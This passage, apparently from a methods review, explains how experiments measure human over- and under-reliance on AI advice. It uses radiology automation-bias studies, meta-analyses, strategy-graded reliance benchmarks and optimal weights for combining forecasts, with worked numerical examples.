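An experiment on brain scans shows why this matters. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged scans with and without an AI. On scans where the AI flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable when working alone and 23.3% when they saw the flag. For very experienced readers the figure was 63.3% both times. Without the unaided readings, it would have looked as though the AI had misled the very experienced readers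 in more than a third of their ratings, when in fact their overall rate didn't change. (Each figure rests on only 30 ratings.)

A hospital can draw only limited conclusions about a real product from Dratsch and colleagues' result. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. An incorrect rating may also make no difference to care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a similar experiment with trainee doctors, groups BI-RADS categories by what a doctor would do next, so confusing categories 1 and 2, both benign, does not count as an error.

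Simple arithmetic can't reliably correct for the high error rate, because people's response to a wrong suggestion probably depends on how rare wrong suggestions are. Inexperienced radiologists were 60 points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. If the suggestions caused the whole gap, and the gap stayed the same at any error rate, an AI that is wrong 30% of the time would cause 18 extra wrong ratings per 100 mammograms, and one that is wrong 3% of the time would cause about two. But *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment where people caught more of an automated system's failures when it failed more often, though still fewer than when they did the work manually. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people with a more reliable aid accepted right advice more often (93% against 88%) and, when the display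 was highly transparent, were worse at rejecting wrong advice. Radiologists might therefore be more likely to follow a wrong suggestion from a product that is almost always right than they were in the experiment.

On the other hand, a high error rate can make a machine look more harmful than any product a hospital would buy. According to research cited in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people may do worse with an automated aid than without one once its reliability drops below about 70–75%. The simulated AI was right in 28 of the last 40 cases, or 70%.

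The error rate can also change whether researchers find over-use or under-use, even if people behave almost identically. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

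If we take the expected payoff as the baseline, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth $0.45 per attempt and one that succeeds half the time is worth $0.25. The value fell by 20 cents but the bids fell by only 6. So people greatly undervalued the good tool and slightly undervalued the bad one. A researcher who had tested only the bad tool would have reported that people judge the machine about right. (Some participants may have disliked gambling or doubted that they could write a good prompt, so $0.45 isn't necessarily the right bid.)

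### Which errors and which cases

The share of planted errors that people catch can depend on how large the errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had changed some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four. They also objected to 10% of the AI's correct ratings. Planting only four-point errors could have given the same experts a detection rate almost twice as high as planting only two-point errors.

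An experiment that plants only false alarms can't measure how people respond when the machine misses something, and the two kinds of error may affect them differently. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

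Choosing cases that the machine really gets wrong avoids invented errors, but these cases are unusual in other ways. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analyses 122 questions given to people because the AI had low confidence in its answers. The AI got 46 right and 76 wrong. People who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. This is worrying for a system that sends only its hardest questions to humans, but it is weak evidence of how people would treat the AI's errors on ordinary questions.

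Researchers also decide how common the target is. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer, whereas ordinary screening finds cancer in about 5 women per 1,000. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when 10% of images contained one, and raised false alarms on more than half of the empty images when 90% contained one. A radiologist who expects cancer in half of the images is probably more willing to believe an AI's false alarm than one who expects it in one in 200.

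A good paper reports how many wrong suggestions each participant saw, how the researchers chose them, and how common the target was. If it gives only the machine's average accuracy, we can't tell whether the errors resemble the ones people will meet at work.

### Feedback and the number of cases

People can learn how good a machine is if they find out which of its answers were right. Otherwise, they have to judge it by how often it agrees with them, which makes a machine that shares their mistakes look better than it is.

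Anthis and colleagues showed participants the results of ten demonstrations, then withheld the results of participants' own attempts until the end of the study, so the bids reflect only what participants had learned from the demonstrations. If the researchers had shown each result immediately, later bids would have depended on each participant's luck and skill at writing prompts.

Feedback doesn't always bring people's trust into line with an aid's reliability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants learned immediately how well they had done with an aid whose reliability changed during the experiment. Their performance followed the aid's reliability, but their trust fell in both groups. The study measured trust as an attitude and didn't measure reliance here, so the fall doesn't show that participants stopped using the aid.

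Early cases also shape what people do later. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists started with ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them a reason to believe the system when it began to make mistakes. They also read faster as the experiment went on, which may have been due to practice or to less checking. Reporting early and late cases separately would help distinguish these explanations, which an average over all 40 later mammograms can't do.

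At work, feedback is often slow or absent. A radiologist may learn about a missed cancer only when it surfaces between screening rounds. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone tested it independently. When researchers did, they found it missed two-thirds of cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not notice how badly the program did overall. An experiment that reveals the right answer after every case will probably make people look better at judging a machine than they would be in such a hospital.

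### A real machine or a simulated one

Simulated advice gives the researcher full control over the errors, but it can also remove the clues that people would use to recognise them. Real systems tend to fail on certain kinds of cases, and an experienced user can learn to distrust them there. If a researcher assigns errors at random, participants have no pattern to learn, so their failure to tell good advice from bad is partly a result of the study's design. As a compromise, *Transparent systems, opaque results* used a simulated aid for steering ships away from collisions and programmed it to make more errors on harder problems.

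The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, offers a comparison with Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening with a real AI system. With the AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group.

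These results are compatible. MASAI measured the total effect of a real system, which includes all the occasions when it was right. It didn't measure how often radiologists followed wrong advice. The simulated AI shows what radiologists may do when they get a wrong suggestion, but not how often they will get one. (Almost everything else about the two studies differs too, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of simulation.)

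Papers don't always make clear when the machine was fake, but the phrases "purported AI" and "Wizard of Oz" can indicate it. "Wizard of Oz" means that a researcher secretly produced the machine's output.

### Who takes part

Most experiments use members of the public because they are cheaper and easier to recruit than doctors or judges. People who know the task well can check advice against their own knowledge, so we expect them to follow less of the wrong advice.

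*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares tutors with people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, on the same teaching decisions. When participants saw only the AI's label, the over-reliance rate was 66.0% for tutors and 75.5% for Prolific participants. The paper counts every wrong answer on a question the AI also got wrong as over-reliance, so even the control group, which saw no AI advice, has a rate. That rate was lower than the rate for people who saw suggestions, which shows that the AI did cause some errors. But tutors presumably make fewer mistakes on teaching questions even without AI, so we can't tell how much of the 9.5-point gap comes from better resistance to bad advice and how much from knowing the answers.

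Professionals often have established habits and may be reluctant to use a machine at all, which Fogliato and colleagues give as a reason for testing experts directly. Results from lay participants therefore don't simply exaggerate how much professionals follow a machine. The results for brain scans and mammograms also show that members of one profession can differ from each other more than the tutors differed from the Prolific participants. Volunteers straight out of training are a poor guide to a department of senior radiologists, so a paper should break its results down by experience if the sample is large enough.

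### Stakes, pay and time pressure

Checking advice takes effort, and people who earn the same fee whatever they answer have little reason to do it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports several experiments in which people could decline to answer. In one, when no money was at stake, participants declined 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% with it. When accuracy earned them money, the figures were 39% and 7%. Across the experiments with money, people who had advice became more accurate because they overrode it more often.

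Overriding advice improves accuracy only if the advice is bad enough. With a very good machine, performance-based pay might make people think harder, trust themselves more and score lower. Results from unpaid or flat-fee participants therefore aren't biased in a predictable direction, and any description of the study should report the payment scheme alongside the machine's accuracy.

The importance of a decision may affect how easily advice sways people, even when no payment depends on it. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, radiologists reported critical findings in 67% of flagged cases when they saw the AI's flags immediately and 65% when they saw them later. For non-critical findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing their other results, so it needs a separate test. If the pattern holds, experiments on trivial decisions will exaggerate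 how easily advice sways people on serious ones.

Time pressure makes advice harder to check, but it also leaves less time to read it. When Rosbach and colleagues limited the time for half of their images, pathologists gave the AI's estimates more weight on those images. Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier research that found effects in both directions, including one experiment in which people relied on automation less when time was short. The effect probably depends on whether following the machine is quicker than ignoring it. A laboratory task with no time limit can't show how time pressure affects reliance in a clinic with a queue of images to read.

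### Compared with no advice, another person or the machine alone

The researcher's choice of comparison can also determine whether a result counts as a success or a failure. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives two examples from a set of experiments with the same design.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
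| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People with AI scored 14 points higher than people working alone on the hotel reviews and 9 points higher on the birds. Compared with whichever scored higher alone, people or the AI, they scored 4 points lower on the reviews and 9 points higher on the birds. If the researchers had not measured the AI alone, the hotel reviews would have looked like the greater success, even though people would have scored higher on them by copying the AI.

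Other researchers compare the machine with a human adviser, and their results seem to conflict. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published the experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to human forecasts, which in some of the experiments were their own. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported algorithm appreciation. Their participants made numerical estimates and revised them after receiving advice. They moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from other people.

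The same person can appear to favour algorithms under one study design and their own judgement under another. Suppose someone estimates that a crowd contains 100 people and then receives an estimate of 200. They revise to 130 if the advice comes from a stranger and to 145 if it comes from an algorithm. By Logg and colleagues' comparison, this person appreciates algorithms. But 145 is still closer to their own estimate than to the algorithm's, so if they had to stake their pay on either 100 or 200, they might well choose 100. Dietvorst and colleagues would then conclude that this person prefers their own judgement to the algorithm's.

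Logg and colleagues found some direct support for this explanation, because the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Another difference is that many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the algorithm fail, whereas Logg and colleagues' participants mostly had no record of its performance. So people may start with a fairly high opinion of algorithms in general, lower it once they see errors, and value their own judgement above both algorithms and strangers.

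Among doctors the source may matter less. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study where radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labeled as AI, but followed it just as often. Sánchez describes an experiment where the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be an effect of taking advice from any source. A study without a human adviser for comparison can't separate the two, though a hospital that wants to know whether its AI will mislead doctors may not need that distinction.

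### What researchers can pool

In a meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues averaged the results of 106 experiments that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and both together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. This let them combine accuracy, error and quality ratings on one scale.

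Across 370 effect sizes, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% CI 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be inflated by chance, but this is unlikely to explain the whole loss.

These averages hide enormous differences. About 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better of the two reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Vaccaro and colleagues looked for characteristics of the experiments that could explain it:

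| Experiments | Effect compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| People better than the AI alone | 0.46 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | 0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine, which would fit the results for birds and hotel reviews. Explanations, displayed confidence and the type of participant made no significant difference on average. These factors may still matter in particular settings, since an explanation, for example, may help in one and do harm in another.

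A newer synthesis by the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on experiments with generative AI, and has almost no overlap with the first. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because fewer than one in ten had a measurement of the AI alone.

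In the newer analysis, unlike the first, people doing paid online tasks tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did. The newer analysis also excludes simulated machines. Its authors warn that characteristics of the experiments overlap, so we can't conclude that recruiting online workers causes smaller benefits. These workers may do different tasks.

Both analyses pool performance without measuring reliance, so a manager can't learn from them whether staff should follow the machine more or less.

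Pooling reliance rates directly is harder. Rosbach and colleagues note that their automation bias rate of 7% agrees with earlier medical studies, in which 6% to 11% of decisions changed from right to wrong after bad advice. The agreement means little, because all these rates depend on how often the advice was bad.

### Why rates from different studies don't convert

Readers usually cannot work out missing figures from the published ones, even when many are published. Study A in the table below is the earlier example of 100 yes/no cases. Study B also has 100 cases, and in both studies people keep their answer whenever the machine agrees with it.

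| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 58 | 64 |
| Both wrong at first | 8 | 14 |
| Only the machine right: person switches / keeps | 12 / 10 | 6 / 10 |
| Only the person right: person switches / keeps | 6 / 6 | 0 / 6 |
| Accuracy of the person alone | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the machine alone | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy with advice | 76% | 76% |
| Agreement rate | 84% | 84% |
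| Over-reliance, common rule | 70% | 70% |
| Under-reliance, common rule | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Switch rate | 53% | 27% |
| Relative AI reliance | 55% | 38% |
| Relative self-reliance | 50% | 100% |
| Induced errors | 6 | 0 |

Studies A and B have the same three accuracies, agreement rate, over-reliance and under-reliance, although advice turned a right answer into a wrong one six times in Study A and never in Study B. A paper that reported all six figures would look unusually thorough, but readers still couldn't tell the two studies apart. Any number of induced errors from 0 to 14 fits these figures, because they don't show how often the person and the machine were wrong on the same cases.

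Figures based on first answers may not be comparable either. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment in which teams answered questions with AI help, reports over-reliance of 1.7%. That is the number of right first answers overturned by the AI's wrong advice, divided by all right first answers, including those the AI never contradicted. By the same formula, over-reliance in Study A is 8.6% (6 of 70), although people gave up 50% (6 of 12) of the right answers that the machine contradicted. So the 1.7% can't be compared with the tutors' 66.0%, and the difference doesn't show that one group was more careful.

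Researchers can avoid all of these problems by publishing how many cases fall into each of the eight combinations of right or wrong first answer, advice and final answer. Anyone can then calculate every measure in the table. For numerical estimates, researchers would instead publish the first estimate, the advice, the final estimate and the true value for each case.

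## Computing a standard of correct use

To say that people followed a machine's advice too much or too little, a researcher has to work out what they should have done. The usual standard is that people should follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for example, still uses this standard, recording over-reliance whenever someone gives up a right answer for wrong advice.

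### Grading by hindsight

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the usual standard outcome-graded reliance, and objects that people cannot tell whether they are meeting it until the outcome is known. Suppose an AI predicts that two loan applicants with identical details will both repay. The loan officer accepts both predictions, but one borrower defaults. By the usual standard, the officer was right to rely on the AI for one borrower and wrong for the other, although nothing in the applications distinguished them.

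Fok and Weld prefer a standard they call strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should accept the machine's recommendation when it would be expected to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise. If someone is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should take the AI's answer. That answer will be wrong once in 100,000 cases, and the usual standard will then count accepting it as over-reliance. The strategy-graded standard won't, because the person made the best choice they could with what they knew.

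The two standards agree when a careful person could have found the right answer. In Skitka's experiment, for instance, anyone who obeyed a directive that the gauges contradicted was wrong by both standards. The standards differ most in tasks like predicting re-arrest or loan default, where some errors are impossible to foresee.

They also differ over people who follow a very accurate machine every time. Raees and Papangelis don't consider this appropriate, even if it improves performance, because the users are merely complying. Under the strategy-graded standard, always following the machine is exactly right, provided that nothing helps users spot its mistakes. A hospital that pays a radiologist to catch those mistakes may sympathise with Raees and Papangelis, but it would object because the radiologist adds nothing, rather than because following the machine harms patients.

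Fok and Weld distinguish several kinds of knowledge that affect what a person should expect of the machine. Someone who knows only how accurate they and the machine have been should always side with the one that has been right more often, so they can't do better than the more accurate of the two. Someone who also looks at the case can, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. The recommendation itself may also be informative. If an AI hardly ever raises a false alarm, its alarms need less checking than its all-clears. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation rarely adds anything unless it lets people verify the answer, as a highlighted route through a maze does.

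Good use of advice doesn't guarantee a good result. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them recognise when it is right. Both accept its correct answers and otherwise use their own. With the AI, Avery's accuracy rises from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%. Their reliance is equally good, but their final accuracy differs by 27 points. This is one reason Fok and Weld would rather judge a person and machine by their joint performance.

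### The parts of the calculation

Guo and colleagues turn the strategy-graded idea into a calculation. They imagine a person and a machine who each propose an answer, and a decision-maker who sees both answers and must choose one. In most experiments the same participant proposes an answer and makes the decision, so Guo and colleagues assume that participants answer each case before they see the advice. The calculation requires four things.

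| Ingredient | Meaning | In the re-arrest study |
|---|---|---|
| State | The truth, along with the two proposed answers | Whether the police arrested the defendant again, and both predictions |
| Signal | What the decision-maker can see before choosing | The defendant's profile and both predictions |
| Action | Whose answer to take | The participant's or the AI's |
| Payoff | The score for that answer | $0.50 if it is right, nothing if it is wrong |

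The researcher also has to know how often each state occurs with each signal, and usually estimates this from the experiment's own data. The following quantities can then be calculated:

- The **reliance level** is the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the machine's answer. In a yes/no task it is the same as the switch rate.
- The **best-alone score** is the average score of the person or the machine, whichever is higher. Guo and colleagues call it the rational baseline, because it is the most a rational decision-maker could expect if they had to back one side on every case without looking.
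- The **rational benchmark** is the average score of an ideal decision-maker who looks at each signal and takes the answer with the higher expected payoff. The reliance level of this decision-maker is the correct one.
- The **ideal score at the observed reliance level** is what the ideal decision-maker would get if they had to follow the machine exactly as often as the real person did. They would rank the disagreements by how much better they expect the machine's answer to be, and follow the machine on those at the top of the list.

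The gap between the best-alone score and the rational benchmark is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sets of answers. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (benchmark − ideal score at the observed level) / (benchmark − best-alone score)

discrimination loss = (ideal score at the observed level − actual score) / (benchmark − best-alone score)

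Reliance loss comes from following the machine too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. Both are measured as lost score rather than as distance from the correct reliance level, because the same distance can lower the score in one task and have no effect in another. For instance, if the person and the machine are both guessing, every reliance level leads to the same score.

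(Explanations never raise the benchmark. The machine's explanation adds nothing to the case and the machine's answer for someone who can draw every possible conclusion from those two. It can only help real people get closer to the benchmark.)

### The 100 cases again

Suppose the 100 yes/no cases from the earlier example are X-rays. The person and the machine disagree on 34 of them. Ten of these 34 X-rays show a metal implant, which makes the machine less accurate, and the person can see the implant before deciding.

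| Disagreements | Cases | Machine right | Person right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No implant | 24 | 20 | 4 | Follow the machine |
| Implant | 10 | 2 | 8 | Keep own answer |

The calculation goes as follows.

1. The person gets 70 cases right alone and the machine gets 80, so the best-alone score is 80.
2. The ideal decision-maker follows the machine when there is no implant and the person when there is one. This gives 20 + 8 right answers, plus the 58 cases where both were right from the start, so the benchmark is 86.
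3. The ideal decision-maker follows the machine in 24 of the 34 disagreements, so the correct reliance level is 71%. The person followed it in 18, or 53%, and therefore under-relied on it.
4. An ideal decision-maker who could follow the machine only 18 times would do so on patients without an implant and expect to be right on 15 of them. They would keep the person's answer on the other six patients without an implant (1 right) and on the ten with an implant (8 right). The ideal score at the observed level is 58 + 15 + 1 + 8 = 82.
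5. The person's actual score was 76. Reliance loss is (86 − 82)/6, or 4/6, and discrimination loss is (82 − 76)/6, or 6/6.

So the person followed the machine too rarely, but most of the loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. (The two losses add up to more than 1 because the person did worse than the machine alone.) Someone who followed the machine on 18 of the 34 disagreements, chosen at random, would score about 75 on average. The person scored 76, which suggests that they made little use of the implants or any other clue.

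The "correct" reliance level, following the machine in 71% of disagreements, is correct only for staff who also know which cases to follow it in. If they choose those cases at random, their expected score is about 77. They would score 80 by following the machine every time, and 86 by following it except on patients with implants.

For the same reason, we can't treat the reliance loss as the gain from fixing reliance alone. Going from 18 to 24 cases adds four points if someone picks the right cases, but less than two if they pick at random. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, trying to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

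A low discrimination loss also does not prove good judgement. Someone who always follows the machine has a discrimination loss of zero, because they never choose between cases. All six points of their loss count as reliance loss, even though the remedy is to learn about implants.

In a study with many participants, researchers should calculate the ideal score for each person separately, as Guo and colleagues do. Suppose half the participants always follow the machine and score 80, while the other half never follow it and score 70. The person-by-person calculation shows that all of them lose points by relying on the machine too much or too little, since none of them discriminates between cases. Using the group's averages would make most of the loss look like poor discrimination, because the group relies on the machine 50% of the time and scores 75 on average, while an ideal decision-maker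 at that reliance level would score about 81.

Guo and colleagues describe the benchmark as an upper limit on what participants can be expected to score, but this holds only if the final answer is always one of the two proposals. In the example, the person and the machine make the same mistake on eight X-rays, and a person who looked at those again could beat the benchmark. The benchmark also leaves out effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that effort can make it rational to follow a machine that is less accurate than oneself.

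### How much the ideal decision-maker should know

The answer also depends on what the researcher lets the ideal decision-maker see.

| What the ideal decision-maker knows | Correct reliance level | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| How often each side wins a disagreement | 34/34 = 100% | 80 |
| The above, and who has an implant | 24/34 = 71% | 86 |
| Which answer was right in every case | 22/34 = 65% | 92 |

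The calculation is supposed to exclude hindsight about which answer was right, but that hindsight can easily return. To find the best choice for a signal, the researcher looks at how often each side was right when that signal appeared. This works for implants because there are ten such disagreements. But every real X-ray is slightly different. If the researcher treats each image as its own signal, each signal has only one known outcome, and the "best choice" is whichever answer turned out to be right. This is overfitting, and here it raises the benchmark from 86 to 92.

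Guo and colleagues handle this by calculating two bounds. For the upper bound, they accept the overfitting and treat the frequencies in the experiment's data as the true probabilities. For the lower bound, they group similar cases with a clustering algorithm and find the better choice for each group. Grouping discards information, which can't improve an ideal decision-maker's expected score, so the result should not exceed the true benchmark. Because groups that are too small would bring back the overfitting, they set some of the data aside and check whether the choices work as well there. More groups bring the estimate closer to the true benchmark but widen the gap in performance between the two sets of data, so the researcher has to balance closeness against overfitting.

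Even two groups can be too many for a small study. If the person and the machine were equally good on patients with implants, the person would still be right in at least eight of ten disagreements about 5% of the time by chance. A researcher who tries 20 possible clues will probably find one that looks as useful as the implants. It is safer to choose the clues in advance, or to find them in one set of cases and calculate the benchmark on another.

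Overfitting changes both the size of the loss and how it is explained. With the benchmark at 92, the ideal score at the observed level is 88, so the person has lost four points through under-reliance and 12 through poor discrimination. With the benchmark at 86, the losses were four and six points. The upper bound makes people look worse at choosing cases because it compares them with someone who knows the answers.

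*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) develops the approach further and calculates how much someone could gain from a piece of information beyond what their decisions already reflect. A hospital could use this to find out whether it is worth training radiologists to take implants into account. If they already do, the gain will be close to zero.

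### Three experiments recalculated

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments whose authors had shared their data. They used the upper bound for their main results and then repeated the analysis with grouped cases.

In 2019, Lai and Tan asked people to identify fake hotel reviews with different amounts of help from an AI. People did better, and accepted the AI's answers more often, when the AI gave more help. They did best when they saw the AI's answer together with its accuracy. The recalculation shows that the AI alone beat people with the AI in every condition, and that even the ideal decision-maker would hardly have improved on the AI. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance. This conclusion is quite safe, since the upper bound exaggerates what people could contribute.

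They also compared participants who saw the AI's accuracy with those who saw a heatmap highlighting the words that influenced its answer. Reliance loss was similar, but discrimination loss was lower for those who saw the accuracy. Guo and colleagues think the accuracy figure helped people recognise when the AI was likely to do better than they would. This is possible, but the figure was the same for every review, so it could not by itself identify those cases. Participants who saw the figure also accepted the AI's answers most often, and discrimination loss tends to shrink as people get closer to always accepting them.

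(The losses are hard to interpret in this experiment anyway, because the gap between the best-alone score and the benchmark is so small. Someone who falls ten points short of the benchmark has a total loss of 167% if the gap is six points and 2,000% if it is half a point. It helps to report the losses in points too.)

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the part of Bansal and colleagues' (2021) experiment that used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues had chosen an AI about as accurate as their participants, which left more room for improvement. People with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI, since they improved accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong.

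Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this explains very little of why they fell far below the benchmark. Nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss. A designer who accepts the original explanation would try to make users more sceptical, while one who accepts the new analysis would try to show them which answers to doubt. The upper bound exaggerates discrimination loss, but the repeat analysis with grouped cases also found that discrimination was the main problem.

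The third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), was about predicting re-arrest. (Fogliato and others' 2022 study of veterinary radiologists is separate.) One group saw the AI's prediction alongside the case (the concurrent protocol), and the other made their own prediction before seeing it (the sequential protocol). The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the recalculation, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. They came closer to following the AI at the right rate, but were no better at choosing when to follow it.

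This is the least secure of the results. The calculation needs first answers, and the concurrent group gave none. The appendix with the grouped cases also describes the opposite effect on reliance loss. That may be a slip, because the appendix says it confirms the main findings, but it would be unwise to choose between the two protocols on this evidence.

Participants in this experiment gave both a probability of re-arrest and a yes/no prediction. Guo and colleagues scored both with the same formula, 1 − (answer − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for re-arrest and 0 for no re-arrest. They conclude that people are better at estimating probabilities. However, someone who knows nothing can score 0.75 by answering "50%" every time, whereas yes/no predictions have to be right 75% of the time to get the same score. Their other comparison is more convincing. People with advice scored higher than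 people alone when they gave probabilities, but about the same when they answered yes or no.

### The best weight for numerical advice

The framework assumes that people take either their own answer or the machine's, which Guo and colleagues list as a limitation. Someone estimating a quantity can choose any value between the two, so we also need a standard for the weight of advice.

The mathematics comes from economic forecasting. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, credits Reid and the team of Bates and Granger, who worked on the problem in the late 1960s, with the first general model for combining forecasts in an optimal way. Let h be the standard deviation of the person's errors, a the standard deviation of the machine's errors, and r the correlation between the two. If the person gives the advice a weight of w, the final error is (1 − w) times the person's error plus w times the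 machine's. Its variance is

(1 − w)²h² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·h·a,

and the weight that makes this as small as possible is

w = (h² − r·h·a) / (h² + a² − 2r·h·a).

Suppose a person's estimates are typically off by 10 points and the machine's by 5. If their errors are unrelated (r = 0), the best weight on the machine's estimate is 100/125 = 0.8. If the correlation is 0.5, the best weight is 75/75 = 1, so the person should adopt the machine's estimate. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5 whatever the correlation (unless they always make identical errors, in which case the weight makes no difference).

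The best weight can also be greater than 1. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 1.33, so someone whose first estimate is 40 and who receives advice of 55 should answer 60. When the two estimates usually err in the same direction and the machine's errors are smaller, the truth probably lies beyond the advice, on the side away from the first estimate. A researcher who clips all weights above 1 would record this correct answer as copying the advice.

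The table shows the typical final error for different weights, with h = 10 and a = 5.

| Weight of advice | Typical error, r = 0 | Typical error, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignoring the machine) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.41 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| 0.6 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 1 (copying the machine) | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Small deviations from the best weight on the machine's advice barely reduce accuracy. If the person's errors are unrelated to the machine's and the best weight is 0.8, any weight from 0.6 to 1 does at least as well as copying the machine. A study that finds a weight of 0.7 in that case has found under-reliance that has little effect on accuracy.

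The weight of 0.41 comes from *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment in which people made forecasts and revised them after receiving advice. The weight of advice was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. If the errors are unrelated, 0.41 is the best weight for an adviser whose errors are about 20% larger than one's own. For an adviser whose errors are half as large as one's own, it is far too low, and simply copying the advice would be more accurate. The figure alone therefore can't show whether people used the AI too little. The measurement is also uncertain. Fitting a single value to the forecast revisions gave a weight of 0.55 for the human expert instead of 0.44. If the best weight were 0.5, the result would change from under-use to over-use.

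The formula has several limits. It assumes that neither the person nor the machine consistently estimates too high or too low, so a researcher has to remove any constant bias first. It minimises squared error, which isn't always the right goal. For example, a pathologist may need to know only whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells. The formula also gives one weight for all cases. If the machine is excellent on clear images and poor on blurred ones, people should give its advice more weight on the clear ones. Someone whose average weight is correct may still rely on the machine too much for blurred images and too little for clear ones.

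The largest practical problem is estimating h, a and r. Rosbach and colleagues' pathology study used twenty images, which are too few to estimate the correlation well. If the measured correlation is 0.5, the true one could easily be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. With h = 10 and a = 5, the best weight could then be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.3, even if we knew both error spreads exactly. As a result, weights that were optimal for past data often perform poorly on new data, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes a correction for series of forecasts over time, but X-rays of different patients don't form such a series.

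When data are scarce, a simple average of the two estimates is a reasonable fallback. If their errors are unrelated, the average is more accurate than either estimate alone as long as the larger error spread is less than about 1.7 times the smaller one. Beyond that, copying the more accurate estimate is better than averaging, unless there are enough data to estimate a proper weight.

### Benchmarks for detection tasks

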